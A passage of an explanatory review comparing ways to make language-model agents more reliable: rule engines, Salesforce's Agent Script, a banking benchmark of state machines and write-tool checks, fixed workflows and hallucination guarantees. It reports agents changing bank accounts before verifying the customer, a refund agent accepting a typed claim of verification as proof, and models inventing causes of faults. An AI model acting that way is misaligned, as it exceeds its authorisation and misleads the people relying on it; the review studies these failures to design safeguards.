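The hybrid decided correctly in all 770 of its runs. The rules did not measurably improve accuracy in short interviews like the Covid-19 chatbot's, but they improved it greatly in the longest ones. Of the model's 50 errors in interviews of 64 and 96 questions, 45 were unsafe. These figures count wrong decisions, not fabrications, and the researchers developed the rule engine themselves.

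In a test of medical triage by telephone with 14 simulated callers, the hybrid was at first right in 243 of 280 runs, against 274 for the language model alone. Handschuh and colleagues traced all the hybrid's errors to one fault in the model that judged the replies. They could find it because the system had recorded each verdict with its reason. After they corrected the fault, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers.

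## Customer-service agents with and without a fixed workflow

A rule engine for an interview only has to choose questions and reach a decision. A customer-service agent also takes actions such as paying refunds or closing accounts, and customers may ask for several things at once or go off topic. The question of how much of this work to leave to a language model became public in December 2025, when The Information reported that executives at Salesforce, a large business-software company, trusted the models less than they had a year earlier.

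### Salesforce and Agent Script

The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reported that Salesforce was moving Agentforce, its product for building agents, towards simple rule-based automation. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, blamed the models' randomness and their tendency not to follow instructions. Agents also "drifted", losing track of the task when a customer asked about something else.

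A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was retreating from language models and said it was using them more deliberately. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models were remarkable but that "the LLM alone is not sufficient", because its reasoning becomes less consistent as a process gets more complex. Thattai added that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or health care.

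Salesforce had announced the change before the report. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph* (October 2025), Mui, its head of Agentforce engineering, described a home builder's agent that helps customers fill in an inquiry form. If a customer asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may fail to return to the form. Agent Graph represents the process as a set of tasks with permitted moves between them, and code records which task the customer is on, much as Genie's runtime does.

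Developers describe these processes in a language called Agent Script, which Shrivastava (2026), in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*, explains with an order-tracking agent. An invented script for the shoe shop might contain:

```
reasoning:
   instructions: ->
      run @actions.find_purchase
         with order=@variables.order
         set @variables.last_day = @outputs.last_day
      | The customer can return the boots until {!@variables.last_day}.
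   actions:
      start_return: @actions.create_return
         available when @variables.is_verified == True
         with order=@variables.order
         with reason=...
```

The lines after the arrow are code. They "run deterministically every time", according to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, so the agent always looks up the purchase. The text after the vertical bar goes to the language model, with the real date in place of the variable. In the last part, the model gets access to a tool for starting a return, but only once the customer has proved their identity. Code supplies the order number, and the three dots mean that the model takes the reason from the conversation.

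The model therefore still interprets the message, fills in some values and writes the reply. It receives the correct date, but this script would not stop it from writing a different one.

It also matters what sets `is_verified`. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a test in which an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and an early refund agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. In the newer design, the agent can reach the refund step only after a verification function reports success. But Agent Script also lets the model set variables from what the customer says, and a developer who let it set `is_verified` this way would bring back the old fault.

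Neither Mui nor Shrivastava compares the same agent with and without a script. Mui reports significant improvements in resolved cases and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's help site, but gives no figures, and the comparison is with a site that customers had to browse. Morgan recalls that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had put the accuracy of the company's agents at about 93%, but that figure is not evidence of what scripts add.

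But in one of Salesforce's own accounts, *The “Intern” in the Machine*, a looser instruction worked better than a strict rule. A service agent was recommending competitors' software to customers. The team first banned it from mentioning other companies' products, but then it could not help customers connect Salesforce to software they already had. The team solved the problem by telling the agent, in ordinary language, to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it worked for Salesforce.

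### Three agents and 97 banking tasks

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) makes the kind of comparison missing from Salesforce's accounts. It uses τ-Knowledge, a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a bank, with a language model playing the customer. On average, a task requires about 19 of the bank's 698 documents and nearly 10 tool calls. The documents also contain the names of many tools, such as `close_bank_account_7392`, which an agent cannot guess because they include random digits. An agent completes a task only if it takes every required action and leaves the bank's database in exactly the right state.

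The researchers gave the same model and tools to three agents:

- The unscaffolded agent has only the benchmark's standard instructions and decides for itself what to do.
- The skill-file agent also has three text files in its prompt. They explain how to conduct the conversation, how to search the documents, and what each banking operation requires. No code enforces them.
- The state-machine agent works through phases that code selects: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. In each phase, the model gets a short instruction and only some of the tools.

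Suppose a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise their credit limit. During triage, the state-machine agent finds the customer's record. Code moves the conversation to verification and then to planning, where the model lists the two requests. Code sorts the list using five keyword rules and puts the credit limit first, because the bank doesn't raise limits while a dispute is pending. The agent works through the list, and when it is empty, code moves the conversation to confirmation. Customers who only want information go to an advisory phase, and repeated tool failures can lead to an escalation phase that ends the attempt.

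Lim and colleagues tested five models in two retrieval conditions. With perfect retrieval, the prompt already contained the documents needed for the task. With embedding retrieval, the agent had to search for them, and a small neural network returned the passages closest in meaning to its query. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Perfect: no scaffold | Perfect: skill files | Perfect: state machine | Embedding: no scaffold | Embedding: skill files | Embedding: state machine |
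|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1 | 28.1 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.2 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 7.5 |

Finding the right documents mattered much more than the choice between no scaffold and skill files. Without a scaffold, every model succeeded less than half as often when it had to search.

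To compare the agents, the researchers used a paired test. Some tasks are easy for every agent and others defeat them all, so these tasks do not help to choose between two designs. The test counts only the tasks on which the two agents had different outcomes. If the designs were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. These are the totals over the five models:

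| | Only the scaffolded agent succeeded | Only the unscaffolded agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files, perfect retrieval | 36 | 49 |
| Skill files, embedding retrieval | 37 | 22 |
| State machine, perfect retrieval | 22 | 95 |
| State machine, embedding retrieval | 24 | 37 |

Over both conditions, skill files gained 73 tasks and lost 71, which is almost no difference. Lim and colleagues conclude that the files help when retrieval is poor, but the evidence is only suggestive. The results in the two conditions differ significantly, but chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 37 to 22 about 7% of the time. The pooled totals also include the same 97 tasks for each of the five models, so the disagreements are not fully independent. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that skill files consistently improved accuracy with good retrieval. That finding disappeared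 when the researchers paired the tasks and used the same simulated customer throughout.

With perfect retrieval, the state machine did significantly worse on four of the five models. With embedding retrieval, the split of 24 to 37 could be due to chance. But every agent failed most of those tasks, so the state machine had less room to do worse.

This result is very different from Genie's, whose runtime raised task completion from 22% to 83% with GPT-4 Turbo. The models here are newer, but the designs also differ. Genie lets a user interrupt a form at any point, whereas this state machine withholds tools that belong to another phase, even if the model needs them. It also requires a particular type of response in some phases and prompts the model again if it gives another. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro with perfect retrieval, the agent repeated a failing call at least four times in a row in 6.7% of tasks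 with the state machine, compared with 1.1% without a scaffold.

The experiment tested only one state machine, and a better one might have done less harm. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, and when they repeated some runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the totals changed by about three tasks. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. Technical failures removed some runs, including 17 of the state machine's 97 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and perfect retrieval. Counting the lost runs as failures did not change the conclusions.

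### Wrong values in account changes

Lim and colleagues did not count fabrications in the main experiment. The closest measure is the accuracy of write arguments, the values an agent supplies when it changes the database. Inventing an account number or a reason for a dispute lowers this score, but so does misunderstanding the customer or copying a real value from the wrong document.

Skill files raised this accuracy in all ten combinations of model and retrieval condition, by between about 1 and 11 percentage points. Such a consistent gain is unlikely to be chance. The state machine lowered accuracy in nine of the ten combinations. The exception was Qwen3.5-Flash with perfect retrieval, where accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.8%. The worst case was Claude Haiku 4.5 with perfect retrieval, where it fell from 51.5% to 16.7%.

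The skill files may have helped simply because they contain useful information. They add about 4,600 tokens of text, including the arguments each operation needs, and the state-machine agent did not receive this text. The difference in results may therefore partly reflect the information each agent received rather than its scaffold. Better arguments did not lead to more completed tasks overall, perhaps because a task that needs several changes usually fails if one of them is wrong.

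In a side experiment, Lim and colleagues ran three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters as unscaffolded agents. One of them, LFM-2.5, made 20 calls to tools that don't exist, such as one for finding a customer by phone number. The three models completed at most 6.5% of tasks and rarely got as far as changing anything. In one task, Gemma-4 looked up the same customer 27 times.

### Checking the phase and checking the action

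The state machine was supposed to guarantee one thing in particular, that the agent verifies the customer's identity before it changes anything. Lim and colleagues call a change made before verification an unauthorised write. They later tried a simpler safeguard on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with perfect retrieval:

| | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
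| State machine, which checks the phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| No scaffold, with a check on write tools | 0.0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

When the state machine selects the execution phase, it checks whether the customer has proved their identity and, if not, sends the conversation back to verification. But it can select the wrong phase. If it classifies the conversation as a request for advice, for example, this check doesn't run, even if the model calls a tool that changes an account.

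The simpler safeguard uses code to check every call to a write tool. The agent works without phases, keeps all its tools and decides what to do next. If it has not yet recorded a successful verification, the code blocks the call and returns an instruction to verify the customer first. None of the agent's 467 writes came before verification.

Such a check should produce zero if the code works. It is more informative that the agent still completed about as many tasks as before, since the difference between 49.0% and 46.2% is within chance. The check more than doubled the cost. Lim and colleagues attribute this to longer conversations, although the agent without the check had broken the rule in only about 4% of tasks. They tested the check on one model and only with perfect retrieval.

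The rule covers the order of events but not the values, so it would not catch a wrong amount in a verified customer's transfer. It may also be too broad. Lim and colleagues count a request for a human agent as a write, so if the rule applies to those requests, a customer who cannot prove their identity may be unable to reach a person.

An Agent Script can control the route by moving the conversation to a verification topic, or control the action by putting an "available when" condition on the refund tool. The condition is safer if the agent can reach the tool by more than one route, provided that code sets the condition's variable.

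The other conditions in the experiment show that scaffolds can reduce unauthorised writes when a model often makes them. With perfect retrieval and no scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unauthorised writes in 41.7% of tasks. Skill files reduced this to 15.6% and the state machine to 11.7%, but the model also completed fewer tasks with either one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and embedding retrieval, however, the state machine raised the rate from 2.1% to 9.5%.

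These rates depend on the simulated customer as well as the agent. With perfect retrieval and no scaffold, Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorised writes in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini played the customer, but in 10.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The apparent benefit of skill files under perfect retrieval also disappeared when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customer. A company that tests an agent with only one kind of simulated customer could easily misjudge how often the agent breaks the rules.

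### The case for fixed workflows

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that language models should not choose the order of steps at all when the order is known. Each choice has some chance of error, and the errors add up over a long task. Suppose a model chooses correctly with probability p at each step and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of getting n steps right is

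pⁿ

If a language model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time. A loop in ordinary code always runs the required number of times.

The calculation understates the reliability of models that correct their mistakes and overstates that of code that misjudges the situation, as Lim's state machine sometimes did. Qi and colleagues support their case with a system that operates a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a loop in code, it completed 86.8% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The leaderboard run used a different system, so the loop may not explain the whole gap, and the benchmark measures completed tasks rather than false statements.

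A PayPal study, *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025), describes a language for specifying the steps a shopping assistant follows. In a test on 1,000 real customer sessions with GPT-4o, the system built with this language completed 89% of tasks, compared with 78% for the old system. The average number of steps fell from 9.2 to 6.4.

However, the old system was also a workflow, which developers had written as a chain of functions in an ordinary programming language. The test therefore compares two ways of building a workflow and includes no agent without one. GPT-4o had the same tools in both systems, and the new language lets it choose among them at some steps. Daunis does not explain how the study judged success and does not count invented products or prices.

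*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) includes an agent without a fixed workflow. It uses two artificial tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order. One version forced the model to use a particular tool at each step, checked the output and allowed a limited number of retries. Another version had the same controls and also required the model to submit a plan in a set format, and code rejected any plan that did not match the permitted steps.

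Dhage ran each version 100 times per task and model, and measured how many runs left exactly the same record as the most common run:

| | No fixed workflow | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixed steps alone made the contract runs less repeatable, which Dhage traced to the wording of the plans. Two runs could take the same steps and give the same answer, yet count as different because one plan had "load_document" and the other "Load Document". The version with a checked plan records a standard form of the plan instead of the model's own words, which accounts for much of its improvement.

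The models also had little room to improve on the tasks themselves, since they already succeeded in at least 97% of runs without the checked plan. Repeatability can matter to an auditor, but it doesn't protect against fabrication, because a system that gave the same invented answer 100 times would score 100% on this measure.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) reports the largest gain. Qiu, Ye and colleagues built a system at Alibaba in which experts write a workflow as ordinary code, and the code calls a language model only for limited jobs. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must plan a trip that meets the user's requirements, such as a budget, and obeys common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. To enforce the restaurant rule, the code removes restaurants already in the plan before the model chooses one.

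With Claude Sonnet 4, the system met every requirement and rule in 35.56% of plans, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a multi-agent system from Google. Qiu and colleagues report that their system broke common-sense rules 11 times in 1,000 tasks, compared with 275 times for ATLAS.

These figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports that only 54.44% of the system's plans obeyed all the common-sense rules, so at least 455 plans in 1,000 must have broken at least one. The 35.56% success rate equals 64 successes in 180 tasks, and the benchmark's smaller validation set has 180 tasks. No whole number of successes in three rounds of 1,000 tasks gives that rate. The ATLAS figure is possible with 1,000 tasks but not with 180, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks.

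In a second test, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the fixed workflow did better simply because it contains more knowledge of the rules. They put all of its rules into the other agents' prompts and ran 100 tasks. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the fixed workflow 37.2. The researchers describe the score as the average share of requirements and rules satisfied, but the workflow would score about 71 on that measure based on the main results, so the numbers look more like the percentage of plans that passed. If so, the test is fair evidence that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt, at least with this model.

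The workflow broke 336 of the users' explicit requirements, compared with 265 for ATLAS. The workflow's developers had written checks mainly for the common-sense rules, which are the same for every trip. A budget or preferred cuisine differs from user to user, so a system has to read it from the request before any code can check it.

Alibaba also uses such workflows to diagnose software faults, with checks that guard directly against fabrication. One workflow investigates crashes in an Android app. If code cannot match a crash to a line in the app's source, it passes the case to a person, so the model does not have to guess which team is responsible. Another check stops the report if code finds no recent change that could have caused the crash. Qiu and colleagues say false reports fell from about 30% to 8%, and attribute the drop to these two checks. The figures come from everyday operation,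 not a controlled experiment.

They also tried removing some of the checks but do not report how many runs they made. In a workflow for servers that run out of memory, the model received an empty dataset and invented a memory leak to explain the fault. In the Android workflow, it blamed a file that did not exist.

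## What the cases share and where they differ

Alibaba's crash workflow and the banking test both put structure around a language model, but with different effects. The checks in Alibaba's workflow kept the model from blaming a file that did not exist, whereas the state machine in the banking test mostly kept agents from finishing their tasks. The last column of this table gives the structured design's result first and the baseline's second.

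| Design | What the structured part decides | What the model still writes | Baseline | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-Step text planner | which facts go in each sentence, and their order | the wording | neural generator with the same facts, no planner | repeated or invented facts in 139 texts | 3 and 29 |
| FROST with deletion | which names, dates and numbers stay in the plan | the draft plan and the summary | same training data, no plan | share of the summary's entities found in the article (harder articles) | 74.6% and 36.1% |
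| Ivy, formal model | the content placed in the prompt | the whole explanation | Ivy with an informal model | correct answers to 20 questions | 13 and 13 |
| WikiSP | the answer, taken from Wikidata | the query, and guesses in the fallback | GPT-3 without Wikidata | wrong answers to 454 questions | 3.7% and 7.1%, if users catch every misparse |
| CALM | the next step and, by default, every reply | short commands | Rasa's older intent-based assistant | scripted conversations passed, of 71 | 68 and 34 |
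| Robot with a grammar | the formal expression | a simpler version of the instruction | language model that writes the formal expression | instructions read correctly | 70.4% and 94.3% |
| Genie Worksheets | the next step | queries, field values and replies | GPT-4 Turbo with the same databases | conversations in which the user finished the task | 82.8% and 21.8% |
| LLM+P | the sequence of actions | the problem file | GPT-4 planning alone | working plans for 140 tasks | 97 and 24 |
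| Intent Engine | which constraints and units are allowed | the constraints and their values | same model, best single prompt | unsupported constraints (rate per response) | 0.0084 and 0.1341 |
| Danish public-service chatbot | the questions and the outcome | its reading of typed answers | none | nothing | no measurement |
| Banking agent with a state machine | the phase, and the tools available in it | everything else | same models and tools, no phases | tasks that only one of the two agents completed (perfect retrieval) | 22 and 95 |
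| Banking agent with a check on write tools | whether a change to an account goes ahead | everything else | same model and tools, no check | tasks with an unauthorised write | 0% and 4.3% |

Researchers counted unsupported content for only three of the twelve rows: the text planner, FROST and Intent Engine. For the other rows, they mostly counted finished tasks, working plans or correct answers. An answer that doesn't match the reference answer isn't necessarily made up. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that it may be valid but missing from the list of accepted answers.

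Most of the remaining errors are in the parts the model still writes. WikiSP can return real facts in answer to a wrong query, LLM+P fails because of faulty problem files, and Intent Engine's leftover errors are mostly wrong values. The banking state machine is the exception, because its code could choose the wrong phase.

### Four effects behind one number

A system may hallucinate less because it has better data, fewer possible outputs, more freedom to refuse, or a clearer prompt. Developers can often get these benefits without a parser or planner.

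When the baseline lacked data that the other system could use, as GPT-3 lacked Wikidata in the comparison with WikiSP, access to that data probably explains much of the difference. The Genie study is better evidence of the effect of structure, because both assistants searched the same databases.

Restricting outputs to a closed list prevents the system from inventing them, as it did with the factory assistant's station codes. But the system can still choose the wrong item, as the lookup of Wikidata identifiers sometimes did.

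Refusals lower the hallucination count even if the remaining answers are no better. Part of Intent Engine's result comes from correctly rejecting faulty requests. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows refusals going too far. It combined an instruction to abstain with a further mechanism, and counted a hallucination whenever a model answered a question it should have declined. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, both from 2024, already scored zero, so the extra mechanism could not improve on that. Both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full system lowered the rate only from 6% to 4%.

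Structure can also help just by describing the task better. A single well-written prompt brought two small models close to Intent Engine's best score, and most of the household robot's safety gain came from putting the rules in its prompt. The robot experiment is unusually informative because it tested the rules with and without the checker.

The shoe shop could separate the four effects by adding one thing at a time and asking the same questions after each change. It would start with the bare model, then add the return records, a clear prompt, permission to decline, a closed list of rules, and finally the parser and runtime. None of the studies in the table ran this whole sequence.

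### The arithmetic of misparses and fallbacks

Whether a parser pays off depends on how often it misreads requests and how often the bare model would have gone wrong. Let c be the coverage and p the share of covered requests that the parser misreads. Let q be the rate of bad answers after a correct parse, r the rate after a misparse, and f the rate in the fallback. A bad answer is either a fabrication or an answer to the wrong question. The share of all requests that get a bad answer is

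c[(1 − p)q + pr] + (1 − c)f

Suppose, with invented values, that the shop's system covers 80% of requests and misreads 8% of those. It gives a bad answer to 1% of the requests it reads correctly and to 60% of those it misreads. The last figure is below 100% because some misreadings do no harm, for instance when the customer notices the wrong date. The structured path then contributes

0.8 × (0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.6) = 0.8 × 0.0572 ≈ 0.046

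If the system refuses every other request, f is zero. Bad answers make up 4.6% of all requests, or 5.7% of those it answers. If it passes the other requests to the bare model, the result depends on how good that model is:

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model that errs 20% of the time | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Structured system that refuses uncovered requests | 4.6% | 75.4% | 20.0% |
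| Structured system with that model as fallback | 8.6% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Bare model that errs 5% of the time | 5.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Structured system with that model as fallback | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0% |

The same parser more than halves the errors of the weaker model and slightly increases those of the better one. If the bare model has the same error rate b on every kind of request, coverage affects only the size of the difference and not its direction. As long as r is larger than q, the structured path helps when

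p < (b − q) / (r − q)

If b is 20%, the parser is worth having as long as it misreads no more than 32% of requests. If b is 5%, that limit drops to 6.8%, so this parser, which misreads 8%, is not worth having.

Misreadings account for 4.8 of the 5.7 percentage points of error among the covered requests, so removing every bad answer after a correct parse would lower the error rate only to 4.8%. A confirmation question that caught half of the harmful misreadings would lower it to 3.3%, and the structured system would again beat the better model.

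What the scorer counts matters just as much. If the scorer counts only fabrications, and these are no more common after a misparse than after a correct parse, then r equals q. The system that refuses uncovered requests would then have a hallucination rate of 0.8% of all requests, although it gave bad answers to 4.6%.

The formula assumes that the system can tell which requests it covers. It treats each request separately, although an early mistake can affect the rest of a conversation. It also gives every bad answer the same weight, whether the system misstates an opening time or sends money to the wrong person. The bare model also has to work out what the customer means, so its rate b has to include its misreadings.

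The least realistic assumption may be that the bare model does equally well on covered and uncovered requests, because developers usually cover the common, simple requests first. Suppose the weaker model errs on 12% of the covered requests and 52% of the rest, which still averages 20%. The structured system with this fallback then gives bad answers to 15.0% of requests, rather than 8.6%.

### Accuracy and yield

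The system that refuses uncovered requests gives far fewer wrong answers than the weaker bare model, but also slightly fewer right ones. Accuracy, the share of delivered answers that are right, rises from 80% to 94.3%. Yield, defined here as the share of all requests answered correctly, falls from 80% to 75.4%.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a similar pattern in a November 2026 benchmark of pipelines that extract records. The benchmark covered six layers of checks that developers can stack on a model. Voting among outputs and asking the model to correct itself withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and the first extraction step limited the yield of the whole pipeline. InfoQ advises developers to improve that step before adding checks, and to replace generated values with lookups in ordinary code where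 they can.

A checker can recover answers when its feedback describes the fault well enough for the model to correct it, as in the household-robot study. Voting shows that outputs disagree, but not which one is right or what is wrong with the others.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a weak check can reduce yield. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which builds software for banks and insurers, and propose an architecture called HALO with six layers of defence. One check searches the source for the names and figures in a response. They tested a simplified version of this check on 2,700 responses from older models, in which people had marked unsupported passages. Without the check, 65.1% of the responses were free of hallucination. Withholding the half with the weakest support raised this to 76.0% of those delivered, but yield fell to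 38% of all the responses.

### "Zero hallucination" by construction

Rasa also used the phrase "zero hallucination" when it launched CALM. Such guarantees can hold, but only for particular outputs under particular conditions. On a developer blog, Microsoft (2026) describes a program that turns log entries into a structured document. The model only chooses a section for each entry and fills in the fields developers have marked for it. Code builds each record from the original log and adds the model's answers by matching entry identifiers.

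| Design | What the code guarantees | Condition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM with default replies | the customer reads only text that people wrote | developers leave rewording and generated answers off | an outdated reply, or a reply to the wrong question |
| Microsoft's log document | every record comes from the log, and the copied fields match it | the log is right | an entry in the wrong section |
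| Identifier lookup after writing | every identifier exists in the store | the store is right | the wrong person or place |
| Solver in LLM+P | every step is possible and the plan reaches the goal | the files describe the real situation and the user's goal | a valid plan for the wrong task |

These guarantees are useful because a program can enforce them however the model behaves. In all four designs, though, a language model still interprets something, and the guarantees do not cover its interpretation.

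Răduță and colleagues use "zero hallucination" more loosely. They call it "a property a system enforces", but concede that some hallucinations will still get through. They argue that several layers together let few errors past. If two checks each miss 5% of hallucinations and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% get past both, but if both miss the same ones, 5% get through.

Their test does not show that combining checks helps. They measured how often a check gives a hallucinated response a worse score than a sound one, where guessing would achieve 0.5. The search for names and figures achieved 0.640, a language model acting as judge achieved 0.846, and averaging the two checks' scores gave 0.841. They suggest that another way of combining the scores might work better, but did not try one.

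The paper also calls the search a strong detector of hallucinations in text written from structured records, where its F1 was 0.776. The published scores imply that about 64% of those responses contained a hallucination, so flagging every response would have given about the same F1, 0.78. Nobody has tested all six layers together, and the paper's example of an insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8% is invented.

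HALO's check on single values is more promising for catching invented values than for catching misreadings. In a worked example, a total of €1,234.56 gets the full score of 1.00 because it appears in the document beside "Total Due:". Swapping two digits lowers the score to 0.30. By the same weights, a real amount taken from the wrong line of the document would get 0.60.

### An argument that hallucination control is impossible

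Karpowicz (2025) raises a stronger objection to "zero hallucination" in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. The paper argues that under certain conditions no model can achieve all four properties of an ideal answer: it reports the model's knowledge truthfully, shows no more confidence than that knowledge supports, draws on every relevant part of the model, and is the best answer the knowledge allows. Suppose a user asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model knows only that the talks took place. It can admit that it does not know the outcome, which may disappoint the user, or invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%.

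The argument has three versions, each with its own assumptions. One treats parts of the network as bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge. A theorem from economics then implies that a scheme for pooling this knowledge cannot be truthful, efficient and financially balanced when the bidders compete over the same facts. Another treats the parts as forecasters, whose scores fail to balance when they disagree about the probability of the word that actually comes next.

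The last version concerns the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a simplified transformer with m parts, each part gives every possible next word a score, and the network adds these scores. For part i, let Zᵢ be the sum of e^(score) over all the words, and let Z be the same sum for the combined scores. Then

Γ = log Z₁ + … + log Zₘ − log Z > 0

The gap Γ is always positive because multiplying the separate sums produces every term in Z and some others. In Karpowicz's example, a tiny network correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", and the gap is 5.56.

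A positive gap therefore does not mean that the answer is false or that the network is overconfident. For example, if both parts of a hypothetical two-part network give each of two possible words a score of zero, each part and the combined result are split 50–50, but Γ is log 2, or about 0.69. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap stays positive when all the parts agree, and that dividing the same network into parts differently changes the gap without changing any output.

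The title is therefore much stronger than the theorems. Karpowicz says the theorems do not prove that every model or query must fail, and leaves testing to later work. Real networks also may not meet the conditions of the auction version, because their parts need not behave like bidders with private knowledge.

The discussion of hybrid systems is more useful for judging parsers and planners. Karpowicz considers a system that finds passages in trusted documents, shows them to the user unaltered, and then has a language model summarise them. Karpowicz argues that this moves the problem without removing it. The search may miss a relevant passage, the user may not understand the passages well enough to spot an error, and the summary still depends on a model that combines conflicting signals. If the system stopped after showing the passages, or filled a template with a database value, it would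 avoid the last problem because no model would write the answer, though a model might still have misread the question.

Karpowicz also proves that a program can check whether evidence supports an answer if the answer makes a finite number of claims and the program can decide whether each one follows from the evidence. The shop's date arithmetic meets these conditions, but a free-text reply first has to be broken into claims. The program doesn't check whether the evidence itself is true, so if a document wrongly says that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, the program will accept the claim that water boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest.

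Karpowicz discusses three objections. The first is that better engineering may keep reducing hallucinations, and Karpowicz accepts that it can improve the trade-offs. The second is that a low enough rate may be all that users need, which Karpowicz accepts may be true for many uses. The third is that outside sources may supply what the model lacks, but Karpowicz expects them to shift the problem because they can be incomplete or contradictory. The second objection seems decisive for anyone deciding whether to add a parser, because a shop needs to know how often its system will be wrong, and none of the three theorems gives a rate.

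The older proof that no model can avoid hallucination on every input is no better an argument for scaffolds. Cossio concludes from it that models need outside aids such as knowledge bases, guardrails or human control in safety-critical decisions. That may be good advice, but the proof also applies to a model combined with a parser and a database, because the combination is still a computable system.

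### How variation passes through a fixed process

Fixed code gives predictable results only if its input is predictable. Hosted language models can give different outputs for the same request even at settings meant to prevent this, partly because of rounding and the way providers group requests into batches. If a parser reads "3/5" as 3 May on one run and 5 March on the next, the shop's date arithmetic will correctly produce 2 June and then 4 April.

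Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting the model vary within a limited part of the process and checking its result before anything else relies on it. People set the conditions of this exit check in advance, and the model cannot change them. Two results, y and y′, count as equivalent if they agree on every property that matters to later steps:

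π(y) = π(y′)

Here π picks out those properties and ignores the rest, such as wording.

In their example, a coding agent adds a check on international bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment system. One run passes all the tests. Another uses an unapproved software library, so the exit check rejects it. A third organises the code differently but behaves the same way, and it passes. But if nobody has specified whether the system should accept lower-case account numbers, two versions that treat them differently can both pass.

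The boots question has the same weakness if the exit check only applies the 30-day rule to the parsed date. If the shop has the order on file, the check could catch the misparse by also comparing the parsed date with the order.

Mandl and colleagues recommend a check before any irreversible action, like the check on write tools in the banking test. If the action's correctness is also hard to check, they advise requiring human approval or not using a language model. They have not tested these guidelines. As evidence that researchers can measure such controls, they cite Dhage's experiment, which measured repeatability rather than fabrication.

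### How much error current models leave to remove

The better the bare model, the fewer misreadings a parser can introduce before it does more harm than good. Developers' own reports are the obvious source for a current error rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the improvements that these models share with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) all assess hallucination on cases that users had flagged.

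Flagged cases can help compare one model with the next, but their error rate cannot serve as b in the formula. Users presumably flag conversations where something seemed wrong, so these cases should contain more errors than ordinary use. The shop's customers also ask about orders and return rules that a general test would not include.

Tests of particular tasks give a better idea of b, which varies widely between them. Two small open models with a good prompt invented something in only about 1% of their responses to the cloud operators' requests, so a pipeline could reduce that rate only slightly. Claude Opus 4.7 got about half of the retail database questions wrong, and a language model working alone reached the wrong decision in nearly half of the longest artificial interviews.

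These results suggest that current models have more room to improve at interpreting questions and following long procedures than at avoiding invented values when they have the data. A runtime can help with long procedures, but a parser helps with interpretation only if it interprets requests better than the bare model.

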